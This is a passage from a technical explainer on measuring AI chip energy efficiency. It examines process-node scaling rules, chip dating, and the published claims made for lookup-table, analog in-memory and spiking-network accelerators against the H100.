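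An operations-per-watt figure can leave out memory. Jokic and colleagues say that papers on low-power chips often ignore the energy used to communicate with external memory and sensors. They also warn that the metric is misleading at low power, where a chip may spend much of its energy just staying on. In one survey they cite, a chip delivered a twentieth of the speed on its datasheet.

Speed and efficiency also trade off within a single chip, because lowering the voltage saves energy but slows the circuits. A small 5-nanometre test chip that Dally describes reached 95.6 TOPS/W, far above any figure for the H100, but it did so with 4-bit numbers, half of its inputs set to zero and the lowest voltage in its range. At its lowest clock speed, 152 million cycles per second, it can perform about 0.3 trillion operations per second. Matching the H100's peak 8-bit speed would take more than 6,000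 of these chips at that clock speed, plus the memory and wiring to connect them.

Measuring delivered work avoids most of these problems. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a benchmark for inference hardware and software, replays real coding sessions that can grow beyond 100,000 tokens and reports total output per megawatt alongside the speed each user gets. A chip with high peak efficiency and slow memory would do badly on it. But the result also depends on the serving software and the chosen model, so a buyer can learn which system delivers more work for its power, but not how much of the advantage is due to hardware.

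## Can chips made on different processes and in different years be compared fairly?

Separating the effect of a chip's design from that of its manufacturing process requires estimating how the same design would have performed on another process. Engineers usually do this by multiplying the published figure by a conversion factor. For a move from 28 to 7 nanometres, defensible factors for operations per watt range from below 3 to nearly 6, but the classical textbook rule gives 64.

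### Why smaller transistors use less energy

A digital chip represents ones and zeros by charging and discharging the gates of its transistors and the wires between them. Each gate or wire has a capacitance, which is the amount of charge it holds per volt. Charging it draws energy from the power supply, and all of that energy has turned into heat by the time the circuit discharges again:

switching energy = capacitance × voltage²

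In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out how to make transistors smaller, faster and more efficient by dividing every length and voltage by the same factor, K. Sarangi and Baas (2021) list the consequences of this method, now called Dennard scaling, in *DeepScaleTool*. Capacitance is proportional to the area of the gate divided by the thickness of its insulating layer, so it falls by a factor of K² ÷ K, which is K. Switching energy is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by a factor of K × K², which is K³. Halving every length and voltage therefore cuts switching energy to an eighth.

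Transistors also switched K times faster, and the power each one used fell by a factor of K². Since K² times as many fitted into the same area, chips got faster without running hotter.

Dennard scaling broke down when supply voltages stopped falling as fast as transistor dimensions. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, and a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold if the transistor is to stay fast. But some current leaks through even when a transistor is off, and lowering the threshold by about a tenth of a volt raises this leakage roughly tenfold. Sarangi and Baas attribute the slower decline in thresholds, and therefore in supply voltages, to leakage. In the talk *Architectures for the AI Era*, Jouppi (2025), one of the designers of Google's TPUs, dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004.

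If voltage stays fixed, switching energy falls only as fast as capacitance, by a factor of K instead of K³. Each new process still brings that smaller saving, according to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026).

### What the node name leaves out

Both rules need a value for K. The ratio of the two node names was a good value when the names gave real lengths, but now it can be too high or too low.

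Transistor area should shrink by the square of the ratio between process sizes, which is a factor of 345 from 130 to 7 nanometres. Sarangi and Baas estimate 755 from Intel's published data, while earlier equations from the same laboratory, by Stillmaker and Baas (2017), give 110. From 28 to 7 nanometres the square is 16, but two recent accelerator papers use smaller factors. *SegFold* (2026) uses about 8 for a whole design, and *UpDown* (2024) gets 6.7 for its logic, the circuits that calculate and control.

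Energy has improved far less than area. The best evidence is Google engineers' update of Mark Horowitz's table of energy per operation, which extends it from 45 to 7 nanometres. *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* (McLellan, 2021) reports the gains below. For comparison, the ratio of the node names is 6.4 and its cube is 266.

| From 45 to 7 nm | Reduction in energy |
|---|---|
| Average | 2.6× |
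| Reading on-chip memory (SRAM) | 1.3× to 2.4× |
| Sending a signal along a given length of wire | less than 2× |
| Reading external memory (DRAM) | 6.3× |

Wires gain little from shrinking because their capacitance per millimetre barely changes. As each wire shrinks, its neighbours move closer, and the capacitance between them stays about the same. Thinner wires also have more resistance, which slows signals down. *Design benchmarking to 7nm with FinFET predictive technology models* (2012) warned that simple extrapolation across nodes could produce "pronounced prediction errors" as the electrical effects of wiring grew. *Predictive first-principles simulations* cites an estimate that wires now account for up to about half of a digital system's energy use.

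A related problem is that on-chip memory cells no longer shrink as fast as logic. At 7 nanometres, memory density was about a fifth of what ideal scaling from 65 nanometres would have given, so the wires across a memory of a given capacity are longer than one would expect from the node name.

The large gain for external memory came from packaging. Manufacturers now stack memory dies next to the processor and connect them with wide buses. A 28-nanometre processor with the same memory next to it would get much of the same gain, so a conversion between process nodes shouldn't include it.

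### Converting 5 TOPS/W from 28 to 7 nanometres

To compare a 28-nanometre chip that achieves 5 TOPS/W with 7-nanometre chips, we can scale its efficiency using the ratio of the process names, K = 28 ÷ 7 = 4. The linear rule, which assumes a fixed voltage, multiplies the efficiency by K and gives 20 TOPS/W. The cube rule multiplies it by K³ = 64 and gives 320 TOPS/W.

The cube rule can't be right here because it would require the supply voltage to have also fallen by a factor of four, from about 0.9 volts to less than 0.25. Ordinary transistors barely turn on at that voltage, and 7-nanometre chips normally run at around 0.7 volts.

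The third method, fitted tables, takes the factor from curves fitted to data for successive nodes instead of deriving it from theory. Stillmaker and Baas fitted curves to simulations based on predictive transistor models and an industry roadmap. Sarangi and Baas argue that real silicon is a better guide, and built DeepScaleTool, a spreadsheet covering 130 to 7 nanometres, from Intel's published measurements of area, delay and switching energy.

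DeepScaleTool and the older equations were both tested against figures for the move from 10 to 7 nanometres at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. TSMC's process cut power by 35%. DeepScaleTool predicts a cut of 30%, and the older equations predict 9%. DeepScaleTool is clearly more accurate here, but the test covers only one step. Its 7-nanometre values are also extrapolations, since the Intel data on delay and energy end at 10 nanometres. Predicting a cut of 30% instead of 35% makes its estimate of the remaining power about 8% too high, and an error of that size at each of four steps would compound to about a third.

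The DeepScaleTool paper does not state the 28-to-7 nm factor, which is in the spreadsheet, but its figures for the last step allow a rough estimate. If power fell by 30% at each of the four steps between the two nodes with the clock speed unchanged, energy per operation would fall 4.2-fold, giving 21 TOPS/W. If the 30% applies at the faster clock that each new process allows, energy per operation would fall 5.7-fold, giving 28 TOPS/W. For the same two nodes, *SegFold* uses a power factor of about 5.5, which it calls standard and which would give 27.5 TOPS/W.

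| Method | Factor | Estimate at 7 nm (TOPS/W) |
|---|---|---|
| Cube rule | 64 | 320 |
| *SegFold*'s factor | 5.5 | 27.5 |
| Fitted trend, repeating the 10-to-7 step | 4.2 to 5.7 | 21 to 28 |
| Linear rule | 4 | 20 |
| Google's average gain since 45 nm, as a ceiling | under 2.6 | under 13 |

The last row is an upper limit because the move from 28 nanometres is only part of the move from 45. It is much lower than the fitted estimate because DeepScaleTool describes transistor switching, while Google's figures cover complete operations, including wires and memory. If half of the chip's energy at 28 nanometres goes to logic that improves 5.5-fold and half to memory and wires that improve twofold, the whole chip improves 2.9-fold, to about 15 TOPS/W. The gain will be larger if the design keeps data next to the arithmetic units and smaller if it moves data a lot.

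One set of observations of real designs also favours the lower estimates. *A Scalable Near-Memory Architecture for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that several designs became 1.4 times as fast and used 0.7 times the dynamic power (the power consumed by switching) when they moved from 28 to 14 nanometres. Energy per operation therefore fell 1.4-fold if the power figure is for an unchanged clock speed, or twofold if it is for the faster one. The linear rule predicts a twofold fall and the cube rule predicts an eightfold fall.

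A claim that a 28-nanometre design would beat a 7-nanometre rival is credible if it holds with a scaling factor of 2.5. If it holds only with a factor of 5, its credibility depends on details of the design. If it holds only with the cube rule, it is unsupported.

Any conversion also assumes that both chips run at their usual voltages. The chip in *Lookup Table-based Multiplication-free All-digital DNN Accelerator Featuring Self-Synchronous Pipeline Accumulation* (2025) runs at 0.5 to 1.0 volts and reaches its best efficiency, 164 TOPS/W, at 0.5 volts. By the formula for switching energy, doubling the voltage quadruples the energy, which is as large a change as the linear correction from 28 to 7 nanometres.

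### Below 7 nanometres

Both fitted tables stop at 7 nanometres, but today's most important AI chips use newer processes. *CMOS Technology Scaling Trend*, by Wong, Lee and colleagues, compiles switching energies and densities from the technical literature since 1988, but its main dataset is no longer updated.

*From LLM to Silicon* (2026) uses an automated search to design chips for running a Llama language model at several process nodes, down to 3 nanometres. Its figures imply 2.6 TOPS/W for the 28-nanometre design and 9.1 for the 3-nanometre one, a 3.5-fold gain. The linear rule would give a 9.3-fold gain and the cube rule an 813-fold gain. The comparison isn't a clean measure of the process, because the search chose a different design at each node and all the figures are modelled estimates. The 28-nanometre design covers 3,545 square millimetres, more than four times the area of an H100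 and too large for a factory to make as a single ordinary chip.

Dally's factor of 2.5 for the move from 28 to 5 nanometres is similar in size, though it measures speed, not efficiency. Multiplying the savings that manufacturers announce for each new node also gives a factor for a current process, but this compounds the errors, and manufacturers tend to quote savings for favourable circuits. The public evidence probably can't narrow the gain in operations per watt from 28 nanometres to the 5- or 3-nanometre generation beyond a range of about 2.5 to 6 times.

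### How published comparisons handle the node

*SegFold* shows that converting power figures to the same process can reverse a comparison. SegFold is a design for multiplying matrices that consist mostly of zeros. Its estimated power on a 28-nanometre process is about 2.3 watts, nearly three times the 0.86 watts that its closest rival, Flexagon, uses on that process. On SegFold's native 7-nanometre process, the estimate is roughly 0.42 watts, so comparing the designs as published would suggest that SegFold uses half as much power as Flexagon. The real gap at 28 nanometres is probably smaller than the estimate implies, because the estimate assumes that half of the circuit's signals switch in every cycle, and fewer switch in real workloads.

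Conversion can also enlarge an advantage. *DiP* (2024) presents a 22-nanometre matrix unit that performs 8.2 trillion operations per second per square millimetre. The matrix units in Google's 7-nanometre TPU v4i achieve 3.1, so the new design leads by a factor of 2.6. After *DiP* uses DeepScaleTool to convert the TPU to 22 nanometres, the TPU's figure drops to 0.157 and the lead grows to a factor of 52. Converting by the squared ratio of the node names would have given a lead of about 26. A reader can accept that the design is compact and still doubt the 52, because the conversion multiplied the original lead by about 20.

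Lin and Shah (2025), in *Systolic Array-based Architecture for Low-Bit Integerized Vision Transformers*, say they follow Dennard scaling when they compare their accelerator for image-recognition networks with chips on other nodes, but their formula gives an efficiency gain of K rather than K³. They assume that capacitance rises by K while voltage falls by K. Under Dennard scaling, capacitance per unit of area does rise by K because the insulating layer gets thinner, but the area of each gate falls by K², so the capacitance of each gate falls by K. This apparent error replaces the cube rule with a linear one, which happens to be much closer to what real chips achieve. It also makes their own design compare less favorably with rivals on newer processes.

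*Hardware Acceleration of LLMs* (Koilia and Kachris, 2024) surveys accelerators for language models and uses the Stillmaker and Baas equations to convert results from conventional chips and FPGAs to 16 nanometres. The paper describes converting both performance and energy efficiency, but its converted tables give only speeds. For STA-4, a design on a 20-nanometre FPGA, the conversion raises the listed speed by 49%, from 393 to 587 billion operations per second.

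The survey also estimates the effect of the node experimentally, by compiling the same matrix-multiplication circuit for seven FPGAs on processes from 180 to 20 nanometres and comparing their maximum clock speeds. By this method, STA-4's clock speed rises from 200 to 202.8 megahertz, a gain of 1.4%. (The survey's table appears to swap the converted speeds of STA-4 and its sibling, STA-8, and to omit a decimal point, but the clock speeds are clear.) The first method gives a gain of 49% for the same small step.

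The experiment has its own confound, because the chips differed in product line as well as manufacturing process. A 28-nanometre FPGA reached 216 megahertz while a 20-nanometre one reached 182, probably because the older chip belonged to its maker's high-end line and the newer one to a cheaper range. Two 40-nanometre FPGAs differed by 41% in clock speed.

*UpDown*, a design for irregular programs such as searches through large graphs, uses a more careful method that converts memory and logic separately. After conversion to 7 nanometres, memory takes up most of the chip's area, and leakage from that memory is the largest part of its power. Leakage occurs even when nothing switches, so a rule based on switching energy does not account for it.

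### Why analog circuits don't convert

Koilia and Kachris left in-memory accelerators, which do arithmetic inside the memory that stores the parameters, out of the conversion. They say that the performance of these designs doesn't depend on the process alone. Leaving them out was reasonable, but Koilia and Kachris then use figures from many different processes to conclude that in-memory designs are much more energy-efficient than the others.

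Many in-memory designs are analog. A voltage represents the input, the conductance of a memory cell represents the parameter, and the current through the cell is the product of the two. Currents from many cells add together on a shared wire. Since the multiplication doesn't consist of gates switching between zero and one, the formula for switching energy doesn't describe it. Nikonov and Young (2019), in *Benchmarking Physical Performance of Neural Inference Circuits*, add up the switching energies of the gates for a digital circuit, but for analog transistor circuits they use:

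energy = supply voltage × current × time

The current must be large enough to keep the transistors in their working range. In designs with resistive memory cells, it also depends on the cell material, which isn't determined by the node name. The time includes waiting for signals to settle, and Nikonov and Young add a fixed one-nanosecond pulse for reading resistive cells. None of these quantities has to fall by K when the process shrinks.

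Precision also limits how far analog circuits can shrink. Thermal noise matters more on a small capacitor than on a large one, and where it is the limiting factor, each extra bit of precision takes about four times the capacitance. Digital circuits tolerate the noise because they only have to distinguish a one from a zero. Nikonov and Young assume that analog transistors are four times as wide as digital ones on the same process.

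One study avoids this problem by calculating the energy of every kind of circuit on a common 15-nanometre process, rather than converting figures from finished chips. This removes the process node as a confound but introduces modelling assumptions that favour analog circuits. The study assumes that imperfections in analog devices don't reduce accuracy, and it compares 8-bit digital parameters with analog ones that have 64 levels, or 6 bits.

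Papers on individual analog chips usually correct less than this. *A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro* (2025), which describes a 65-nanometre chip, adjusts area efficiency for the process by the square of the node ratio, but adjusts energy efficiency only for the number of bits. The chip's 2.2-fold lead in energy efficiency over the best earlier chip therefore includes any effect of the difference in process. The lookup-table paper also uses the square of the ratio for area, but scales only the digital part of rival designs that are partly analog. No equally simple correction exists for analog energy, so it is better to give the raw figure with the node beside it.

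### Which date belongs to a chip?

A rate of progress could be calculated from the date a chip's design began, its first silicon was made, it was released or deployed, customers adopted it in volume or, in some cases, a paper described it. The earliest and latest of these dates can be years apart.

Google started its first TPU project in late 2013, according to Jouppi, and the chip was in fabrication in late 2014. Google began using it in 2015 and published the main paper about it in 2017. On the fairest comparison, the H100 of autumn 2022 is about twice as efficient. The yearly improvement between the two depends on which date stands for the TPU:

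| Date used for the TPU | Years to the H100 | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Project start, late 2013 | 8.9 | 8% |
| Fabrication, late 2014 | 7.9 | 9% |
| First use, 2015 | 7.3 | 10% |
| Paper, 2017 | 5.3 | 14% |

An improvement of 8% a year compounds to a factor of 2.2 over ten years, and 14% a year to a factor of 3.7. The choice of date affects the annual rate more when the chips are closer together in time. Google announced its TPU v4 in 2021, but the paper by Jouppi et al. appeared in 2023. If a chip released in mid-2024 were twice as efficient as the TPU v4, the improvement would be 26% a year counting from the announcement and 100% counting from the paper.

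Dating both chips by the same milestone removes most of the error if the delays are similar. Analysts often can't do this, because research prototypes never go on sale and commercial chips may never get a detailed paper. When analysts put both kinds on one chart, they usually date prototypes by publication and products by release.

Prototypes also tend to use old processes, since new ones are expensive. The analog chip above appeared in December 2025 but uses a 65-nanometre process, a generation that entered production around 2006. A chart of efficiency by year would list it under 2025, although its process is nearly twenty years older. A trend line through many such points partly reflects which processes researchers could afford. Correcting for either the process or the date leaves the other uncorrected.

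For a trend in how much energy users need for inference, each chip should be dated by its deployment, because it saves no energy before then. For a trend in design skill, it should be dated by first silicon, because the main design decisions have been made by that point.

### When raw figures are better

A converted figure describes a chip that nobody can buy, so it doesn't help a buyer, who benefits from a chip's better performance even if it comes only from the process. Google's rule, as McLellan reports it, is to design for performance per total cost of ownership, which needs no conversion factor. Total cost of ownership covers the purchase price and about three years of electricity, cooling and other costs.

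A chip converted to another process is not quite the same design. *SegFold* had to add pipeline stages, which split the work into shorter steps, to keep its 28-nanometre version running at 1 gigahertz. Moving a real chip to a new process also means redesigning its memories and physical layout and paying for new manufacturing masks.

The hardware deflator should also use raw figures, because it should include the gains users get from better manufacturing. Converting every chip to 28 nanometres first would make the deflator too small and attribute those gains to algorithms.

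Converting results between processes is useful for judging the design itself, for example when a company is deciding whether to rebuild a promising prototype on a modern process. Even then, a comparison with a rival chip made on the same process is better evidence than any formula. Lin and Shah built their accelerator on a 16-nanometre FPGA and found that it performed 4.5 times as many operations per watt as the GTX 1080, a 16-nanometre graphics chip. This comparison needs no process correction, but the FPGA worked with 3-bit integers and the graphics chip with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Lin and Shah themselves call the comparison "not entirely fair", and the difference in number format could account for the whole lead.

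## Do new methods shown on older processes really beat current GPUs?

When compared using the same number format, process and measurement boundary, new circuits usually beat current graphics processing units (GPUs) by only a single-digit factor, and on a small network. In several cases, nobody has built the complete chip. The published figures make the lead seem larger, at 10 to 100 times. Papers on new circuits often report tens or hundreds of TOPS/W from processes that entered production ten or twenty years ago, while NVIDIA's ratings for the H100 GPU work out at 1.4 TOPS/W with 16-bit numbers and 2.8 with 8-bit ones.

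### Replacing multiplication with table lookup

A network's parameters don't change during inference, so a developer can do any work that depends only on them in advance. MADDNESS, an algorithm that Davis Blalock and John Guttag published in 2021, uses this fact to avoid multiplication:

1. The chip splits its input into short pieces, such as the nine numbers under a 3 × 3 image filter.
2. A decision tree with four levels of comparisons sorts each piece into one of 16 groups. Each group has a prototype, which is a typical piece learned from sample data.
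3. The chip looks up the product of that prototype and the parameters in a table that the developer filled in beforehand.
4. The chip adds up the results for all the pieces.

The answer is approximate, because the chip treats every piece as if it were identical to its group's prototype.

*Stella Nera* (Schönleber, Cavigelli and colleagues, 2023) presents the first accelerator for MADDNESS. The design uses a 14-nanometre process and reaches 43.1 TOPS/W in a simulation of the finished layout with random inputs, not on a physical chip. The abstract reports 161 TOPS/W, which is an estimate for a 3-nanometre process. It was scaled from the 14-nanometre result using DeepScaleTool and a manufacturer's published figures, which together multiply it by 3.7.

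Both figures also depend on what counts as an operation. One lookup replaces nine multiply-accumulates, so Schönleber and colleagues count it as 18 operations. If they had counted only the lookup and the addition that follows it, the 14-nanometre design would reach 4.8 TOPS/W instead of 43.1. Counting 18 is reasonable if the lookup gives as good a result as the multiply-accumulates, since users care about the answer, not how the chip reached it. The same choice arises with chips that skip multiplications by zero.

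The lookup version of a small classifier was nearly as accurate as the same classifier with ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. On CIFAR-10, a test in which a network sorts small photographs into ten categories, it was right 92.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the ordinary version, so it made about 16% more mistakes. Reaching that accuracy took a final round of 1,000 passes through the training data, compared with 200 to train the original. The tables also take up about 1.8 times as much memory as the parameters they replace. That matters little for a small classifier, but it would be a serious problem for a language model, which already strains a chip's memory.

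The next table compares Stella Nera with conventional accelerators and two other lookup designs. The 2025 design comes from *Lookup Table-based Multiplication-free All-digital DNN Accelerator Featuring Self-Synchronous Pipeline Accumulation*, which also lists the measured 2023 chip. For the conventional designs, the table gives the accuracy of the same classifier trained with 8-bit numbers.

| Design | Process | Evidence | TOPS/W | Accuracy |
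|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 8-bit | 14 nm | Published chip | 5.2 | 93.6% |
| Conventional, 8-bit, for phones | 4 nm | Published chip, running a whole network | 11.6 | 93.6% |
| Stella Nera | 14 nm | Simulation | 43.1 | 92.6% |
| Stella Nera | 3 nm | Conversion from 14 nm | 161 | 92.6% |
| Partly analog lookup chip, 2023 | 65 nm | Measurement | 69 | 89.0% |
| Digital lookup design, 2025, at 0.5 volts | 22 nm | Simulation | 174 | 92.6% |
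| The same at 0.8 volts | 22 nm | Simulation | 75 | 92.6% |

Schönleber and colleagues say that their design is 13.8 times as efficient as the next best accelerator, a figure they get by dividing the 161 by the phone chip's 11.6. But the 161 is a simulated peak converted to another process, while the 11.6 is a real chip's result on a complete network, and they note that the phone chip's own peak is higher. The two 14-nanometre designs make a better comparison, since both run at 0.55 volts. The lookup design is 8.3 times as efficient there, though its result is simulated and it is slightly less accurate.

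The only measured lookup chip in the table uses the oldest process and has the lowest accuracy, and its efficiency figure leaves out the circuits that add up the results. Lowering the 22-nanometre design's voltage from 0.8 to 0.5 volts raises its efficiency 2.3-fold but cuts its speed to about a fifth. To get the original speed back, a buyer would have to pay for about five times as many circuits.

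### An analog chip at 97 times an H100?

*A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro* describes a 65-nanometre analog chip whose two headline figures are 24 and 97 times the H100's 1.4 TOPS/W. The higher figure comes from a different setting of the chip, which uses shorter numbers and makes more mistakes. The table corrects for the number format by the designers' own method, which multiplies TOPS/W by the number of bits in each input and in each parameter.

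| | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per input, parameter and output | 4, 2 and 4 | 5, 3 and 5 |
| Average accuracy of five chips | 89.8% | 92.0% |
| Reported TOPS/W | 136.2 | 33.6 |
| TOPS/W × input bits × parameter bits | 1,089.6 | 504 |
| Lead over the H100 at 8 bits (181 by the same method) | 6.0× | 2.8× |
| Lead over the H100 at 16 bits (362) | 3.0× | 1.4× |

The 1,089.6 is therefore 136.2 × 4 × 2, and it describes one-bit operations that the chip never performs. The designers divide it by 499.2, the best earlier figure for a complete system in their comparison, to get a 2.2-fold lead. With the longer numbers, the same method gives 504, a lead of only 1%. The abstract gives the 92.0% accuracy and the 2.2-fold lead in the same sentence, although no single setting achieves both.

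Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's speed, but this method corrects for a fourfold gain, so the H100 looks twice as good at 16 bits as at 8. The right correction is probably somewhere between none and this one, but most of the 97-fold lead still comes from the difference in number format.

The figures are also for a much smaller job than anything an H100 does. The network recognises spoken keywords in 12 categories, and its main layer has 11,856 parameters. The designers built and measured one block, which handles 99% of that layer's multiplications and additions and 80% of its other functions, and simulated or estimated the rest. Separate equipment turns the sound into features beforehand. At the more efficient setting, the system uses 0.41 milliwatts and performs about 56 billion operations per second. Matching the H100's peak 8-bit speed would take about 35,000 copies,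 which would occupy roughly ten times the H100's chip area, not counting any added memory or wiring between them.

Measured efficiency can fall sharply when the measurement includes more than the analog block. The same paper describes a 14-nanometre analog speech-recognition chip from 2023 whose analog part reached 20 TOPS/W. A digital processor ran the functions that the analog part couldn't, at 0.9 TOPS/W, which brought the whole system down to 6.9 TOPS/W. These figures imply that the digital processor performed about a tenth of the operations but used about two thirds of the energy.

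### Spiking networks and two constants from 2014

A spiking neural network imitates the pulses of nerve cells. Each neuron adds up its inputs over a series of time steps and sends a one-bit pulse, called a spike, when the total passes a threshold. Because a spike is only one bit, the receiving neuron adds a parameter to its total without multiplying anything, and it has nothing to add when no spikes arrive.

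Most papers on these networks estimate energy from two figures derived from Mark Horowitz's table for a 45-nanometre process:

energy = 0.9 pJ × additions + 4.6 pJ × multiply-accumulates

The 0.9 is the energy of a 32-bit floating-point addition, and the 4.6 is that plus 3.7 for a multiplication. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) surveyed 17 papers from 2023 to 2026 on large spiking networks. Thirteen used this formula or a close variant, and none measured energy on neuromorphic chips, which are designed to run spiking networks.

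*Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026) makes such an estimate for a spiking network that reconstructs images from the signals of retinal cells. The network performs about 5 billion additions per sample, compared with 68 billion multiply-accumulates for a conventional network. The paper multiplies this 13.6-fold reduction in operation count by 4.6 ÷ 0.9, or 5.1, to reach a saving of about 70-fold. The factor of 5.1 is the same for every paper that uses the formula.

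The factor of 5.1 also depends on the conventional network using 32-bit floating-point numbers, which few developers would choose for efficient inference. In Horowitz's table, multiplying two 8-bit integers and adding the result to a 32-bit integer total takes 0.3 picojoules, a third of the 0.9 that the formula assigns to a spiking addition. Giving the conventional network 8-bit integers would cut the estimated saving from 70-fold to 4.5-fold. If the spiking network also used integers, the estimated saving would be about 41-fold, still counting only arithmetic.

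Some authors acknowledge these limits. *SpikeAD* (2026), a paper on detecting small objects, uses the formula but says that it leaves out memory, data movement, routing and control. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) uses a different formula and calls the result a proxy, not a measurement. Such figures become misleading when a later paper or a news report compares them with the measured energy of a GPU.

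### What the formula leaves out

Oh and Lee built a simulator to estimate how much energy published spiking networks would use on Loihi 2, Intel's neuromorphic chip. They applied it to three networks that classify photographs. Each row of the table includes one more source of energy use than the row above it.

| Millijoules per image | SDT V1 | Spikingformer | SDT V2-31M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure in the original paper | 4.5 | 7.5 | 32.8 |
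| Additions counted as a chip would perform them | 8.5 | 7.4 | 24.2 |
| Reading a parameter for each addition | 185 | 158 | 588 |
| Updating neurons and sending spikes | 249 | 221 | 721 |
| Static power | 353 | 317 | 970 |
| Last figure ÷ original figure | 78 | 42 | 30 |

Memory accounts for most of the difference. Each time a spike arrives, the chip reads a parameter from on-chip memory, so an addition that takes 0.9 picojoules in the formula takes about 23 in the simulation. Oh and Lee got about 91% of the same total when they instead used the energy of a memory read on a 45-nanometre process, so the gap isn't peculiar to Loihi. SDT V1 seems more efficient than Spikingformer in the original papers but less efficient in the simulation.

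The simulated figures are rough. Each network would need 164 to 189 chips, and Oh and Lee took no measurements themselves. They estimated Loihi 2's energy costs by scaling those of its predecessor to fit one published measurement. The simulator's estimate agreed with a second measurement but was 11 to 22 times too low for a third. Even with every uncertain value set in the networks' favour, the original figures would be 10 to 26 times too low. This doesn't show that conventional networks use less energy, because adding memory to the estimate raises the figures for conventional networks too.

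A model labeled "spiking" can also do very little of its computation with spikes. Oh and Lee found that in SpikeGPT, a language model with 216 million parameters, spikes caused only about 0.003% of the operations that read and add a parameter. Its large layers take ordinary numbers as input, not spikes, so on a neuromorphic chip most of its energy would go to dense arithmetic, as in a conventional model.

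### When does spiking save energy?

A fair test compares a spiking network with a conventional one that can express as much. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed how to construct such a network in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*. A neuron that can spike once in each of T time steps produces between 0 and T spikes, so its spike count has T + 1 possible values. A conventional neuron needs log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up, to represent that many values. A spiking network with five time steps therefore corresponds to a conventional network with 3-bit signals rather than 32-bit ones.

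For arithmetic alone, the spiking network uses less energy if

T × spike rate < k × share of nonzero signals

The spike rate is the average share of neurons that spike in each step, and k is the energy of a multiply-accumulate divided by that of an addition. The right-hand side includes the share of nonzero signals because conventional chips can skip zeros too. If T is 5, a fifth of the conventional network's signals are nonzero, and k is 5.1, as in the usual formula, the spiking network would use less energy at spike rates up to about 20%.

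Including the energy used to move data makes the condition much stricter. A conventional network can send its signals in a steady stream, while each spike travels separately and carries its address. Yan and colleagues estimate 3 picojoules per spike, based on the first Loihi chip, and 0.25 picojoules per bit for a steady stream. With these figures and a k suited to 3-bit signals, the spiking network uses less energy only if its spike rate is below about 5.7%. Varying the assumed energy figures by half in either direction moves this threshold between 3.4% and 10.8%. The threshold rises with fewer time steps, to about 8% with three steps and about 30% with one.

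Yan and colleagues then measured the spike rates of matched pairs of spiking and conventional networks. In an image classifier with three to eight time steps, between 5% and 11% of neurons spiked at each step. The spiking version had lower estimated energy use in only one of twelve cases, by about 1%, and used up to 2.3 times as much as the conventional version in the others. On language tasks the spike rate was usually over 30%, and at that rate both networks use less energy if they send all their signals in a steady stream. With T time steps, the spiking network then sends T bits where the conventional one sends log₂(T + 1). For a version of Llama 2 with 15 time steps, that is 15 bits against 4, and the spiking network's estimated energy use was 3.8 times as high.

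Earlier hardware studies support this result. *To Spike or Not To Spike* (2023) estimates that a conventional layer uses 1.84 times as much energy as one time step of a spiking layer. A spiking network that runs for two or more time steps therefore uses more energy than a conventional one if both skip the same share of zeros. *All in one timestep* (2025) concludes from such studies that the advantage of spiking on digital chips comes mainly from neurons that do not fire, and much less from avoiding multiplication.

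In the same model, the spiking network would use 13% to 41% less energy in all twelve image-classification cases if sending a bit in a spike took no more energy than sending it in a steady stream. Even at the original energy per bit, it would use less energy in seven of the twelve cases if each neuron spiked at most once and the time of the spike carried the value.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of spiking networks argue that the critics assume the wrong hardware. *When In-memory Computing Meets Spiking Neural Networks* (Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) notes that around 90% of neurons are silent at any step. It proposes running spiking networks on analog in-memory circuits, which keep the parameters in place and so avoid the reads that dominate Oh and Lee's totals. It also calls for analysis of whole systems, as the critics do, though the two sides reach different conclusions.

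The best evidence for neuromorphic hardware comes from measurements on small jobs that produce a little data at a time. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) reports that a robot controller on Loihi 2 used 12.3% of the dynamic energy it used on a GPU, an eightfold saving. The paper also calls the chip "about 20x more energy efficient", but that figure compares energy multiplied by delay, so it also counts speed. Dynamic energy excludes static power, which Oh and Lee put at 58% to 88% of the total in published Loihi 2 measurements. The GPU draws static power too, so the saving in total energy could be larger or smaller than eightfold.

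The size of the lead depends heavily on how well the competing chip is used. In *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025), a network that removes noise from speech used 1,128 microjoules per step on Loihi 2. It used 36,528 microjoules, 32 times as much, on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. When the Jetson processed ten steps at once, it used 3,720 microjoules per step, which cut Loihi 2's lead to 3.3-fold. The 32-fold lead is a fair comparison for a hearing aid, because new sound arrives every 8 milliseconds and collecting ten steps would take 80. The 3.3-fold lead is fairer for recorded sound. The Jetson also worked with 32-bit numbers while Loihi 2 used 8-bit parameters, so better software for the Jetson might narrow the gap further.

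Without suitable hardware, spiking can increase energy use. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compares a spiking language model with a similarly sized version of GPT-2 on an ordinary GPU. The spiking model ran at a quarter of the speed and, by a rough estimate from power readings, used about three times as much energy per token.

Results from recent chips are more modest than the estimates. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuromorphic processor with 152 small cores that reaches up to 2.7 TOPS/W with 8-bit numbers, close to the H100's 2.8. It reaches that efficiency on conventional networks, using built-in multiply-accumulate circuits. Its clearest advantage is a baseline power below 250 milliwatts, which suits a device that is idle most of the day. Its top speed is 4.5 trillion operations per second, less than 1/400 of the H100's.

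### Three-valued parameters and multiplication by adding

Two proposals for language models are also meant to remove multiplication. BitNet b1.58, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, restricts each parameter to −1, 0 or 1. Multiplying by such a parameter means subtracting the input, ignoring it or adding it. A developer has to train the model this way from the start.

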